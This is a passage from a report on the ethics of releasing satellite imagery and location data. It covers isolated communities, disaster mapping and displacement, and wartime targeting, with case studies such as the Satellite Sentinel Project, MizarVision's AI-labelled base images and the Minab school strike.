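| Authority to control | Communities hold the exact coordinates and choose what to publish | Communities choose which places it must not discuss |
| Responsibility | The group tells them who has asked for the data | The group tells them about misuse and serious errors |
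| Ethics | The group gives weight to harms that the communities identify, including from later uses | The group reviews those harms whenever the agent gains a new ability |

FAIR and CARE can conflict. A precise, well-documented and freely downloadable map of burial grounds would score highly on FAIR but be unacceptable under CARE if the communities had not agreed to it.

Data labels attach a community's wishes to the data. The best-known are the Traditional Knowledge Labels from the organisation Local Contexts, which a community can use to state, for example, that material is sacred or that it does not want commercial use. A licence could bar mining companies from using a map, but a label can only inform them of the community's wishes. Whoever releases a dataset is asked to keep the label with every copy.

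Labels are easier to lose when software uses the data. A model trained on labelled images does not retain the labels, and an agent may never check them unless its developers make it do so. The Orvane group should therefore put each label in the catalogue entry in machine-readable form and have the agent's tools check it before fetching an image.

### When a community cannot be asked

The group can't ask the isolated villagers for consent, because sending someone to ask could cause the harm it wants to prevent. It has to decide what it can infer about their wishes from their isolation.

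Hill and Walker think people stay isolated mostly out of fear. Their 2016 paper with Kesler reports that people interviewed after contact agreed on this, and that they had wanted trade, especially for steel tools. But those interviews leave out everyone who died or who still refuses contact. Even people who want steel tools have not agreed to let any miner with internet access find out where they live. Without consent, it is safest to assume that they do not want their location published.

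Neighbours can advise, but they have interests of their own. The 2016 paper describes an isolated group living between two contacted peoples who favoured contact and feared its raids. The Independent's *Forced contact with Amazon people would be 'genocide', tribe warns* reports that elsewhere, Indigenous peoples who had lived through first contact were protecting isolated groups from it. A government agency can also represent isolated groups poorly, as the dispute over Funai's use of satellite images suggests. The Orvane group should consult several bodies, including at least one Indigenous organisation, and should not publish if any of them seriously objects.

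The group can keep the village's location private and still watch over it. If miners are approaching, the group could give the exact location to the few people who can stop them, and record who received it. It could publish the total area of new mining across the forest without marking the village or the mines closest to it. It should also remove the village's images from any training data it releases. The agent should apply the same rule to a large block of forest around the village, since refusing requests about only one clearing would reveal the village's location.

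## Judging the risk to people in disasters and displacement

The isolated villagers of Orvane are safest if no outsider can find them. A family stranded on a roof in a flood needs rescuers to find it within hours, which is more likely if every rescue team can open a map of the area. But the flood may also have driven people hiding from an armed group onto the nearest dry ground, and the map may show them too.

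### Why speed and openness save lives

A disaster can quickly make existing maps outdated, so rescuers may not know which bridges still stand or which villages are flooded. According to ODI, a research institute, digital mapping is often the first step in coordinating a response and reaching people in need. FP Analytics' *The Eyes Above*, which the imagery company Maxar paid for, reports that radar can outline floodwater under cloud. It also reports that trained software can classify damaged buildings about as accurately as human experts, in hours instead of days. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, responders used new images to plan routes and choose helicopter landing zones.

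Open access to data matters because many organisations respond to a large disaster and most of them need the same map. Three members of a satellite monitoring project in Sudan argued in Global Brief's *Crisis Mapping Needs an Ethical Compass* (2012) that time spent negotiating access to data leads to deaths.

The same map can also help people who intend harm. A burglar can use a list of evacuated streets to find unguarded homes. A map of passable roads shows which way people must be fleeing, and crowds will gather at food distribution points at known times. The article in Global Brief warns that even mapping clinics and food distribution points can attract armed groups. It cites the Pakistani Taliban's threat to attack foreign aid workers after the 2010 floods, but gives no evidence that a map prompted the threat.

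### Demographically identifiable information

Nathaniel Raymond, who ran the Sudan project's operations, coined the term "demographically identifiable information" for data that let someone classify, identify or track a group by a trait such as ethnicity, religion, income or location. Such data threaten group privacy and can be totals, survey results or satellite images.

Relief agencies use roofing material, for example, to estimate which homes a storm will destroy, but in many places it also indicates how poor the residents are. Much coarser images can carry similar information. *Geospatial Foundation Models to Enable Progress on Sustainable Development Goals* (Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can estimate household wealth and child mortality from 30-metre images and night-time lights. It also tests whether they can find settlements without electricity in Malawi.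 At 30-metre resolution, the models would describe neighbourhoods rather than individual homes.

Group privacy is harder to protect than individual privacy, partly because the group may exist only as a category in the mapmaker's software. People in tin-roofed homes near a river may not know that an agency has grouped them together, so nobody objects on their behalf.

Such data can harm a group in three ways. Bias can leave it off the map or put it in the wrong category, so that aid goes elsewhere. The mosaic effect, in which combined datasets reveal what each alone does not, can expose it. The data can also be misused even without a leak, for example if a government uses a map of flood-prone homes to justify evicting the people who live there. One reason these harms go unchecked is that agencies easily put off protection, because it takes time and money now while the harm to an unnamed group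 is uncertain.

The remedies for bias and misuse also conflict. An agency can reduce bias by mapping a neglected minority in more detail, but that makes misuse easier. Leaving the minority off the map may hide them from attackers, but also from the people delivering water.

### The Satellite Sentinel Project

Raymond's project, the Satellite Sentinel Project, is one of the best-documented attempts to protect people by publishing satellite images almost as soon as they arrived. The actor George Clooney and the activist John Prendergast launched it in December 2010, just before southern Sudan voted on independence. They hoped public surveillance of the border would deter a return to civil war. The satellite company DigitalGlobe donated images. UN analysts led the analysis for the first six months, and a team at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative took over in mid-2011.

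The Harvard team tagged every report from the ground with a time and coordinates, laid the reports over new satellite images, and used clusters of reports to decide where to point the satellites next. They also measured vehicles in the images and compared them with lists of each army's equipment. Because they couldn't check on the ground, they wrote only that an object was "consistent" with a tank.

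The Satellite Sentinel Project's *Making the World a Witness* describes its 28 reports from 2011 and 2012. In early 2011 the team saw the Sudanese army building all-weather roads and a fuel depot within reach of the disputed region of Abyei, and warned of an invasion. The army seized Abyei town on 21 May. The project says it predicted the invasion nearly two months ahead, but the warning didn't prevent it.

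In *While We Watched*, Raymond, Davies and colleagues (2013) concluded that the evidence did not show that the project had changed the consequences for armed groups or policymakers as intended. Their conclusion is more credible because they were judging their own work. They suggested that policymakers may have discounted the reports because they had better intelligence of their own and because the project's partners openly campaigned against Sudan's government.

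Sandvik and Raymond (2017), in *The Myth of ICT's Protective Effect in Mass Atrocity Response*, list four ways such monitoring might protect people. It could deter attackers, provoke a public outcry, give governments new intelligence, or warn people in time to flee. They found little evidence that monitoring protects people, and some research suggesting that it exposes them to new risks.

The Sudan project shows how hard each of these is to achieve. Its work appeared in more than 8,000 news articles, yet governments did not respond strongly. Sudanese forces apparently reacted to the reports by hiding. Within three hours of one report's release, helicopter gunships had left the airbase where satellites had photographed them. The team released reports at about seven in the morning, East African time, so that people in danger might hear the news, but Raymond and colleagues do not say how many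 did.

### The capture of the road workers

Events in January 2012 seem to show that one of the reports did harm. On 25 January, the Satellite Sentinel Project's *Siege* (2012) warned that government forces were encircling the Kauda Valley in South Kordofan. The images showed new roads heading towards the valley. According to Raymond in PaanLuel Wël's *Sudan Military May be Poised for Major Offensive* (2012), at least 200,000 Nuba civilians had taken refuge there. Three days later, rebels in the same state captured 29 Chinese workers, whose employer was building a road.

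To conclude that the report caused the capture, someone would need evidence that the report showed the road these workers were building, that the rebels had seen the report, and that they would otherwise have left the workers alone. The order of events doesn't establish any of this, and the project's account of its pilot phase doesn't mention the capture.

Another plausible explanation is that the rebels came across the workers during an offensive they had already planned. The rebels said they had captured the workers while destroying an army convoy in the north-east of the state, according to GPS Daily's *Sudan army frees 14 kidnapped Chinese*. Space War's *UN says 30000 fled recent Sudan fighting* (2012) cites reports to the UN that the rebels took ten villages on the day of the capture. An offensive of that size probably took more than three days to prepare, and rebels who operate in an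 area can find a road crew without a satellite. Laessing and Abdelaziz (2012), in *Sudan rebels holding 29 Chinese workers*, also report the army's conflicting account, that there had been no battle and the rebels had attacked a construction company's compound. Even if the army was right that the rebels were after civilians, that would not show how the rebels found them.

So the report could have helped the rebels, but nobody has shown that it did. The case is still a warning, because the team published the images to protect Nuba civilians, and the same images also showed where other civilians might be at work. A publisher should look for everyone a map exposes, including people unrelated to its purpose.

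Two days after *Siege*, the Satellite Sentinel Project's *Chokepoint* (2012) identified an army base on the main route that civilians were using to reach a refugee camp in South Sudan. Families who heard about the base could avoid that stretch of road. But the report also gave the rebels an estimate of the base's size, with 80 to 90 tents and what appeared to be battle tanks. The rebels reportedly retook the town a month later, but here too the timing is weak evidence that the report helped them. A source told the Enough Project, one of the partners, that smoke in the published images came from a battle for the road, so the fighting had begun before the report came out.

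### El Fasher

More than a decade later, Raymond was doing similar work at Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab. On 26 October 2025, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, claimed full control of the city of El Fasher after besieging it for nearly 18 months. Two days later, TerraDaily reports, the lab published images showing new piles of white objects at a maternity hospital. Other satellite images, which matched eyewitness accounts, showed what appeared to be mass graves and bodies lying along an earth bank.

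Outsiders could not enter the city, and Raymond called the images the only way to monitor what was happening there. But the lab also checks the images against online videos, social media and local news, according to Arab News' *In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher*. The fighters supplied some of this evidence by posting videos of killings they carried out.

Publishing these images of the dead was probably less dangerous than publishing the Sudan project's forecasts. The paramilitaries controlled the city and already knew where they had killed people, so the images gave them little new information. Images of survivors on a particular road out of the city could have given them much more. The images of the dead are valuable as evidence, but they don't show that publication saved anyone, and a publisher whose realistic aim is documentation should not claim protection as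 a benefit.

### Building-damage datasets

Developers need many examples of damaged and undamaged buildings to train software to recognise damage. The best-known public collection is xBD, released in 2019. It pairs satellite images from before and after earthquakes, floods, fires and storms, and contains more than 850,000 building outlines. Analysts gave each building one of four labels, from no damage to destroyed. The files give each outline's longitude and latitude, so a user can link the outline to other data.

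Other datasets cover more area in less detail. The war-damage dataset that Ghamisi and colleagues use has 13,460 image squares, each about 384 metres wide, at 3-metre resolution. Bellingcat's free damage map of Iran uses Sentinel-1 radar to cover a much larger area. Bellingcat released the map in April 2026, after the US government had asked for a blackout on satellite images of the country, according to *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through* (2026), a post on MiGFlug's company blog.

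That map uses a statistical test on each pixel. In its standard form, the score is

*t* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average radar brightness before and after a date, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the spreads around those averages, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of images. Suppose brightness falls by 2 units and the spread is 1.2 in both periods. With one image from each period, a drop of 2 could easily be noise. With 12 from each, the size of *t* is about 4.1, so the ground has almost certainly changed. The test can't tell whether a bomb, a bulldozer or a flood changed it.

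An agent can turn a damage detector's output into a relief plan by adding a population map and ranking the districts by need. It can just as easily list damaged homes whose owners have probably left. In a war, the "no damage" label may be the most dangerous, because an attacker can use it to find the houses still standing in a burned village.

Wrong labels can also do harm without an attacker. Suppose a storm hits two invented districts, Eastbank and Westbank, each with 1,000 homes. Eastbank's homes have large concrete roofs, which are common in the damage detector's training data, and the detector finds 90 per cent of the destroyed homes there. Westbank's homes are small, tin-roofed and built close together, and the detector finds half of the destroyed homes. In both districts it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the homes that survived. The relief agency has 600 tents, exactly enough, and divides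 them between the districts in proportion to the number of flagged homes.

| | Eastbank | Westbank |
|---|---|---|
| Homes destroyed | 200 | 400 |
| Destroyed homes flagged | 180 | 200 |
| Surviving homes flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Total flagged | 220 | 230 |
| Tents received | 293 | 307 |

Westbank lost twice as many homes as Eastbank but gets almost the same number of tents. As a result, Westbank is 93 tents short, while Eastbank has 93 more than it needs.

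The agency can correct the totals by visiting a random sample of homes in each district and measuring the detector's error rates there. The estimated number of destroyed homes is then

*D* = (*F* − *qN*) / (*p* − *q*)

where *F* is the number of flagged homes, *N* the number of homes, *p* the share of destroyed homes that the detector flags and *q* the share of surviving homes that it flags. For Westbank this is (230 − 50) / (0.50 − 0.05), or 400. A single error rate for the whole region would hide the problem. Even the corrected total doesn't identify the 200 families whom the detector missed, so someone still has to go and find them.

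### Questions to settle before a release

Several bodies have written guidance for decisions like these. Under the UN humanitarian office's data responsibility guidelines, responders should agree on how sensitive each kind of data is in a particular crisis and who may receive it. Raymond's former programme at Harvard developed the Signal Code, which *Data and Geospatial Ethics* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health) describes as a rights-based approach. Its rights include access to information and the correction of errors. *Ethics of Location-Based Data in Crisis Situations* (MacEachren, 2019) describes three workshops on location data in crises that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) held in 2017 and 2018. The AAAS principles combine avoiding harm with sharing data openly when that is safe.

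An agency could turn this guidance into seven questions, in this order:

1. Who will act on the map, and by when? If nobody can name a decision that depends on it, there is no reason to accept any risk.
2. Which groups could a reader pick out, using the map alone or with other data?
3. Who might harm those groups, and what would the map add to what they already know?
4. What happens if the map is wrong, and who would go without help?
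5. What do the people on the map want? They may need it themselves, and they often know best who is looking for them.
6. What is the least detailed version that would still support the decision, and who needs more than that?
7. Who will watch for harm, correct mistakes and reopen the decision? A map that is harmless in peacetime can become dangerous when fighting starts.

Withholding a map can also lead to deaths. In 2016, Syrian rescue workers asked Harvard researchers to help them find a way out of Aleppo. FP Analytics reports that the researchers were technically able to help, but moral doubts and gaps in their knowledge kept them from acting. An agency should answer as many of the seven questions as it can before the flood season, because it can't work through them all for the first time while people are waiting for a route.

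### A flood map that shows a hiding place

Suppose a river floods Kelvarra, an invented district with 120 villages. A relief agency maps the water with radar and buys high-resolution images to look for damage. The images also show tarpaulins on a wooded ridge, where about 900 people from a persecuted minority are sheltering after a militia drove them from the next province. Some of the local police sympathise with the militia. The villagers need the flood map today, and the people on the ridge need clean water within two days.

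The agency should decide about each layer of the map separately.

| Layer | Who receives it | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood extent | Everyone | At once | Full detail |
| Passable roads | Everyone | At once, with daily updates | Every road, whether or not aid will use it |
| Damage in villages | Everyone | The same day | Totals for each village |
| Damage to each village building | Repair teams | Once they have agreed to conditions | Outlines and labels |
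| Sharp images | Checked relief agencies | The same day | Villages only |
| Shelters on the ridge | Two delivery teams | At once | Exact location, deleted after use |

Publishing the flood extent carries some risk because it shows where the dry ground is. If only 14 dry patches are large enough for 900 people, the militia has few places to search. But anyone can make the same map from free Sentinel-1 images, so withholding it would delay the militia only slightly and could lead to deaths in 120 villages.

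The agency has to keep the other layers from revealing that people are on the ridge. A public aid route that ended at an apparently uninhabited ridge would show that someone was there, so the road map includes the track to it along with every other usable track. The public total of people needing help should also cover only the villages in the published table. If the agency announced a total of 14,300 and the table added up to 13,400, anyone could work out that 900 people were missing from the table.

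The agency also has to decide whether to tell all 40 relief organisations in the district about the ridge. Suppose this would bring help a day sooner and cut each person's risk of dying from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, saving 3.6 lives on average. If each organisation independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the location, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 per cent. If only two delivery teams are told, it is 2 per cent. If one leak in four led to an attack that killed 90 people, expected deaths from leaks would be 7.4 with 40 organisations and 0.4 with two teams. Telling all 40 would therefore lead to more deaths on average, because it would add about seven deaths from attacks and prevent fewer than four through faster help.

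These figures are guesses, but the agency can use them to see which guess matters. If the chance of a leak from each organisation were below about half of one per cent, the wider list would prevent more deaths than it caused. The agency should also prepare for the water to rise. If the water threatens the ridge and only the army has helicopters, the agency should phone the families' representatives and ask whether the families want the army to know their location.

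## Judging the risk to military and other sensitive sites in wartime

The militia near Kelvarra has no satellites, so it could learn something from a published image of the ridge that it had no other way to learn. A state at war usually has satellites, spies and allies, which makes it much harder to judge what one more public image adds. In the best-known recent case, MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, China, used AI to label aircraft, air defences and ships in satellite images of American bases. It posted the results online before and during the 2026 Iran war. A source in US military intelligence says the posts helped Iran to choose targets.

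People who make this accusation often treat three separate claims as one: that anyone could get the images, that the AI labels made them more useful, and that Iran struck targets because of them. Plenty of evidence shows that the images were available, but little shows what the labels added, and no public evidence links a particular strike to a particular post.

### What MizarVision posted

MizarVision started in 2021 and operates no satellites. The Chinese government owns 5.5 per cent of the company, Zwartz and Calderwood reported in *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (ABC News Australia, 2026). MizarVision is separate from the Chinese military but holds the certificate that firms need to supply it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*.

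In the week before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, MizarVision posted labelled images of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia at least half a dozen times. A post on 24 February showed where the base's Patriot air-defence systems were, and one on 27 February showed dozens of aircraft. Less than 48 hours after the 27 February post, Iran hit the base and fatally wounded an American service member.

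Other posts showed F-22 fighters at an Israeli base and an American aircraft carrier leaving Crete, according to Defence Industry Europe's *MizarVision publishes AI-processed satellite imagery of U.S. military assets*. MizarVision also posted pictures of Iranian drones, an Australian frigate's route and a chip factory in Taiwan.

MizarVision combines images with the signals that aircraft and ships broadcast to avoid collisions. According to The EurAsian Times, it published a report on American refuelling aircraft in April. Stealth bombers seldom broadcast their position on a mission, but the aircraft that refuel them often do, so the company tried to infer the bombers' movements from the tankers'. This is another example of the mosaic effect. Nobody has independently confirmed the results, and it is unclear how much of the work AI did.

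### Where the images came from

Vantor said it sells no images to Chinese entities and, during conflicts, limits requests for areas where American and allied forces are operating. Planet Labs said MizarVision was not a customer and that it had checked that the images posted during the war did not come from its satellites. Airbus did not respond. However, some of the posted images appear to be Vantor's and Airbus's.

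Vantor's statement could be true even if the pictures are its own. A company that knows its customers may not know who they share copies with, and news outlets also publish satellite images that anyone can save.

Chinese satellites probably supplied some of the rest. On 13 March MizarVision boasted that Chinese satellites had photographed F-22s in Israel, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, believes that the company buys many images from China's Jilin satellites. The EurAsian Times, however, reports that the images came from Western satellites rather than Chinese ones. China's foreign ministry said only that the images came from open sources and that using them was routine market practice.

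So the claim that the images were available is sound, though they may not have been available immediately. A person who knows MizarVision's platform told the Washington Post, whose story the Inquirer carried, that the company had no real-time access to American images. A post may therefore be dated later than the picture it shows, sometimes by long enough for an aircraft to have left.

### What the AI labels added

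Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* states that automatic labels let a user identify equipment in minutes instead of hours. This is plausible because analysts spend most of their time searching. But neither Army Recognition nor the US officials who spoke to reporters described a test comparing identification with and without the labels.

A label identifies an object in a satellite image but can't locate it more precisely than the image does. According to ABC News' *Chinese AI Helping Iran Target US Forces with 'Incredible Precision'* (2026), analysts said the enhanced images could help Iran hit targets to within a third of a square metre. Any such precision would have to come from the image itself, since a half-metre pixel already covers a quarter of a square metre without a label.

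Labels can also be wrong. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the American military's targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions such as poor weather, Maven was right less than 30 per cent of the time. Those figures are old, and MizarVision's software may be better or worse. At 60 per cent accuracy, a picture with 50 labelled aircraft would have about 20 wrong labels, so a careful military would check them before firing expensive missiles.

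Iran has trained analysts who can tell a tanker from a fighter, so the labels would mainly have saved them time. The labels would be more useful to a small armed group or a sympathiser living near a base. Michael Dahm, a specialist in aerospace and China at George Washington University's Elliott School, told ABC News that the problem comes when an image reaches someone close to the base who can act on it quickly.

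American officials and intelligence experts disagree about how serious the threat is. Some analysts suspect that Chinese firms exaggerate. They point out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, took Beijing by surprise. MizarVision says it had tracked the preparations for months.

### Whether Iran struck targets because of the posts

The strongest evidence comes from a source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), who spoke to ABC News in early April. The source said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards monitored MizarVision's posts and used them to decide what to hit first, and that specific equipment the company had identified "clearly became targets". A second US government source confirmed that this was the classified assessment. That shows that the agency believes the claim, but not how good its evidence is. The agency may have intercepted messages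 that it can't reveal.

The public can see only the order of events, which is weak evidence by itself. The case's entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Chinese AI Startup Publishes Satellite Intelligence on US Military in Middle East* (2026), says in careful wording that publication reportedly "coincided" with later attacks.

Coincidence can mislead. Suppose a company posts images of 20 of a country's 40 bases, and an enemy who never sees the posts attacks 20 bases.

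| | Bases in the posts | Number struck | Other bases | Number struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bases | 16 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Small bases | 4 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| All bases | 20 | 13 | 20 | 7 |

The enemy struck 65 per cent of the bases in the company's posts and 35 per cent of the others. Base size explains the difference, so it isn't proof that the enemy was reading the posts. The enemy struck 75 per cent of large bases and 25 per cent of small ones, whether or not they were in the posts, and the company posted mostly about large bases.

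A fair test would compare bases of similar importance. A strike that copied one of the company's mistakes would be stronger evidence. If the company had labelled a water tank as a radar and Iran had then hit the tank, the strike would be hard to explain unless Iran had used the label. Nobody has reported such a case.

The closest thing to a public match is also at Prince Sultan Air Base. An Associated Press investigation, published in Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026), found that Iran attacked radars first and hit a portable one at the base in the first two days of the war. MizarVision had shown air defences there on 24 February. The investigation doesn't establish that the radar was among those defences, and Iran had other ways to find it.

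### Iran's own satellite

In April, the Financial Times reported on leaked Iranian military documents about a Chinese-built satellite called TEE-01B. The Irish Times published the full investigation as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of the satellite, which its maker, Earth Eye, had already put into orbit. Another Chinese company, Emposat, provided the software and ground stations to run it.

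TEE-01B takes images at a resolution of about half a metre, compared with about 5 metres for Iran's best earlier military satellite. A refuelling aircraft 40 metres long is a pale smudge spanning 8 pixels at 5 metres, but at half a metre it spans 80 pixels and is recognisable as an aircraft. According to the documents, the satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base on 13, 14 and 15 March. On 14 March President Trump confirmed that American planes there had been hit, and five refuelling aircraft were damaged.

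Beijing dismissed the report as untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*. But Iran clearly had good images from some source, because it published pictures of more than a hundred of its strikes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) recounts how Washington Post reporters compared these pictures with older Planet Labs images and newer, coarser European ones and found them genuine. The magazine adds that there is no evidence Iran used images from any American supplier.

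A state with its own satellite might still read MizarVision's posts, because one satellite can't watch every base each day and free posts could suggest where to point it. In that case, the posts would have been useful to Iran but not necessary, and removing them would have prevented few strikes.

### Help from Russia

In the first days of the war, people familiar with US intelligence told Bertrand, Sciutto and colleagues at CNN that Russia had been supplying Iran with satellite images of American troops, ships and aircraft. CNN could not tell whether any single attack could be linked to the images. The White House press secretary said that Russia's help was "not making a difference" (SCETV). The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later confirmed that Russia was aiding Iran, according to the Middle East Institute (2026).

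According to a Ukrainian intelligence assessment reviewed by Reuters, Russian satellites made at least 24 surveys of 46 sites in 11 countries between 21 and 31 March, and attacks followed on some of the sites within days. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a reason to publicise such help, but the list may still be accurate.

In September CNN published its own analysis, based on satellite tracking data and two US officials. It found that Russian satellites had passed over targets shortly before Iran attacked them, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary, *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East*. Passes alone prove little, because if a fleet can see a base on four days in ten, the chance of at least one pass in the three days before any attack is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, even if nobody ordered an image.

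The attack of 27 March on Prince Sultan Air Base, which destroyed an E-3, a large and scarce radar aircraft, shows how hard it is to credit an attack to one source of information. MizarVision had counted seven E-3s at the base before the war. Iran's own satellite photographed the base about two weeks before the attack. A Russian satellite photographed it days before the attack, and again the day after to assess the damage, according to the Ukrainian assessment as Newswav reports it. The Russian image from before the attack looks the most useful for finding an aircraft that can move, because it was the most recent. However, a post under MizarVision's name said that the E-3 had stood in the same spot for weeks. If so, Iran could have found it with an older image, or with help from an observer outside the base.

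### The sanctions of 8 May

On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese companies, each for different conduct. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the State Department said that Earth Eye had provided satellite images to Iran and that Chang Guang, a satellite operator, had photographed American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests. It said only that MizarVision had "published open-source images detailing U.S. military activity".

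The department nevertheless penalised MizarVision, like Earth Eye, under a provision that covers arms-related services or assistance to Iran. In effect, it treated public posts as assistance to Iran. That reading is broad enough that a news outlet or research group that labels military images could reasonably worry about it. The fact sheet lists no strike that resulted from a post.

The sanctions freeze any assets MizarVision has in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with it. The company responded with a job advertisement that included a screenshot of the sanctions notice and wrote that it would "accept with a grin and keep charging forward". China's foreign ministry called the sanctions illegal and promised to protect Chinese companies.

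### The Houthis in 2025 and Ukraine in 2024

Chang Guang had faced a similar accusation before. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had given satellite images to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, to help them target American warships and international shipping in the Red Sea. The State Department repeated the accusation in its fact sheet, again without identifying a specific image or attack.

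If the accusation is true, the images probably mattered more to the Houthis than MizarVision's posts did to Iran. The Houthis have no satellites, and they were looking for ships, which move. Chang Guang also allegedly supplied them directly, so there would be little doubt that they saw the images.

Ukraine was worried that Russia might exploit images of Ukrainian territory from ordinary commercial sales. In May 2024 it announced an agreement with several satellite companies, which it did not name, to limit the distribution of these images. Russia has its own military satellites, so commercial images would only have added to what it could already see, but extra images can be valuable when targets move. Dahm argues that commercial images the United States passed to Ukraine in real time influenced the fighting to Russia's disadvantage.

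The risk of selling an image depends as much on what other sources the buyer has as on what the image shows. A picture of a port might be very useful to an armed group with no satellites but add little for a state that already has one overhead. Screening customers may not catch such a group, because it is unlikely to order under its own name.

### Fixed sites and moving forces

An old picture of a headquarters is nearly as useful to an attacker as a new one, while an old picture of an aircraft may show only where it used to be. If an object is equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that it is still where an image shows it is

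*P* = *e*^(−*t*/*s*)

where *t* is the age of the image and *s* is the average time that such an object stays in one place. The stays in this table are invented.

| Object | Average stay | After 6 hours | After 2 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile missile launcher | 12 hours | 61% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| Parked aircraft | 3 days | 92% | 51% | 1% |
| Temporary camp | 60 days | Almost 100% | 97% | 79% |
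| Headquarters building | 20 years | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The formula leaves out habits. Aircraft often return to the same parking places, so an old image can show where to look next, and a long series can show when a site is full. The forces in the picture can also change how long they stay in one place on average. Asked in the spring about other countries sharing intelligence with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "ultimately we move things around". Two regional officials told the Associated Press that the United States has since moved aircraft and air defences out of the Persian Gulf.

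Nobody can move a headquarters in that way, and its location is seldom secret. Vandermeersch (2026) examined four large American bases for Bellingcat's *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* and found dozens of Google Maps labels, readable without AI, that identified headquarters, sleeping quarters and fuel points. At one base in Kuwait, Iran had destroyed the building labelled as the main headquarters. Experts told Vandermeersch that such labels could have helped Iran, but cautioned that it had other intelligence.

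A new image of a fixed site can still reveal whether an attack worked. An attacker who can see whether a radar is burning or intact can decide whether to fire at it again or save the next missile for another target. According to the leaked documents, Iran used TEE-01B before and after strikes. A publisher should therefore treat an image of a damaged base in the first days after an attack as more sensitive than an image of the same base in peacetime.

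People move around within a fixed site, and a satellite image of a barracks doesn't show whether anyone is inside, but phone location data might. Vandermeersch notes a Reuters report that US officials believed someone was using commercially sold location data to target American troops.

Civilian sites have the fewest defences. TEE-01B also photographed a container port, a power and desalination plant and an aluminium smelter in the Gulf. Everyone nearby knows where a desalination plant is, and its operator can't disperse it or hide it in a hangar. For such a site, the risk of a release depends on whether it shows something that a street map doesn't, such as which working part of the plant would cut off the most water if it failed.

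### Old data and the strike on a school in Minab

Satellite imagery can be dangerous when it shows a target correctly, but an old image or a wrong label can also turn civilians into a target. On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed at least 120 children, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Iranian authorities put the total death toll at 175 or more.

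Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike, and that it was a targeting mistake. American forces were attacking a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base that had once included the school building. Officers at US Central Command set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

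According to Just Security, an online law and security journal, the building was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. These changes were visible from above, but a decade later the DIA still labelled the building in its data as part of the military installation.

In September, American media reported more from officials involved in the inquiry. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports, describes an American analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command had also expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

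How much AI contributed is still disputed. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, people familiar with the bombing campaign said human analysts had missed the changes in the images. Both accounts could be right, since people may have failed to update the record and then trusted software to catch the mistake. As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not published its findings, and the government had not publicly accepted responsibility. The officials' accounts agree that the information about the site was old.

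Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that even if nobody meant to hit a school, the United States had a duty to take all feasible precautions and clearly did not. Checking the age of a label is one of the easiest precautions. If a military has a list of 1,000 buildings correctly labelled as military, and 1 per cent of those still in military use become civilian each year, about 96 labels will be wrong after ten years without an update (1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent). A review that catches nine in ten of these errors would still leave about ten civilian buildings on the list.

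Images showing a school in Minab already existed, but the old label remained in use, so more images would not have been enough to protect the children there. An AI agent could make this mistake harder to notice by placing an old label on a recent image, so that the whole result looks current. Li's test with planted map records showed that a model may rely on a false record even when the image contradicts it.

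Anyone who releases labelled images of a conflict should therefore record, for each building, when the image was taken and when someone last checked what the building was used for. If the second date is missing or years old, the label should read "unknown", even if the building's earlier use is known.

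## Choosing whether to delay, coarsen or withhold imagery

Someone who holds a sensitive image can publish it late, publish it with less detail or withhold it. Each option hinders relief workers, reporters and researchers, so it is worth first finding out whether it would also hinder an attacker. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised a test for this in *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study of the maps and location data that US federal agencies had made public. RAND asked whether the data would help an attacker, whether the attacker could get them elsewhere, and what society would lose if agencies withheld them.

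The researchers examined 629 federal datasets. At most 37 (fewer than 6 per cent) looked potentially useful to an attacker, and at most six (fewer than 1 per cent) looked both useful and hard to replace. They considered none of the datasets critical, that is, necessary for an attack to go ahead.

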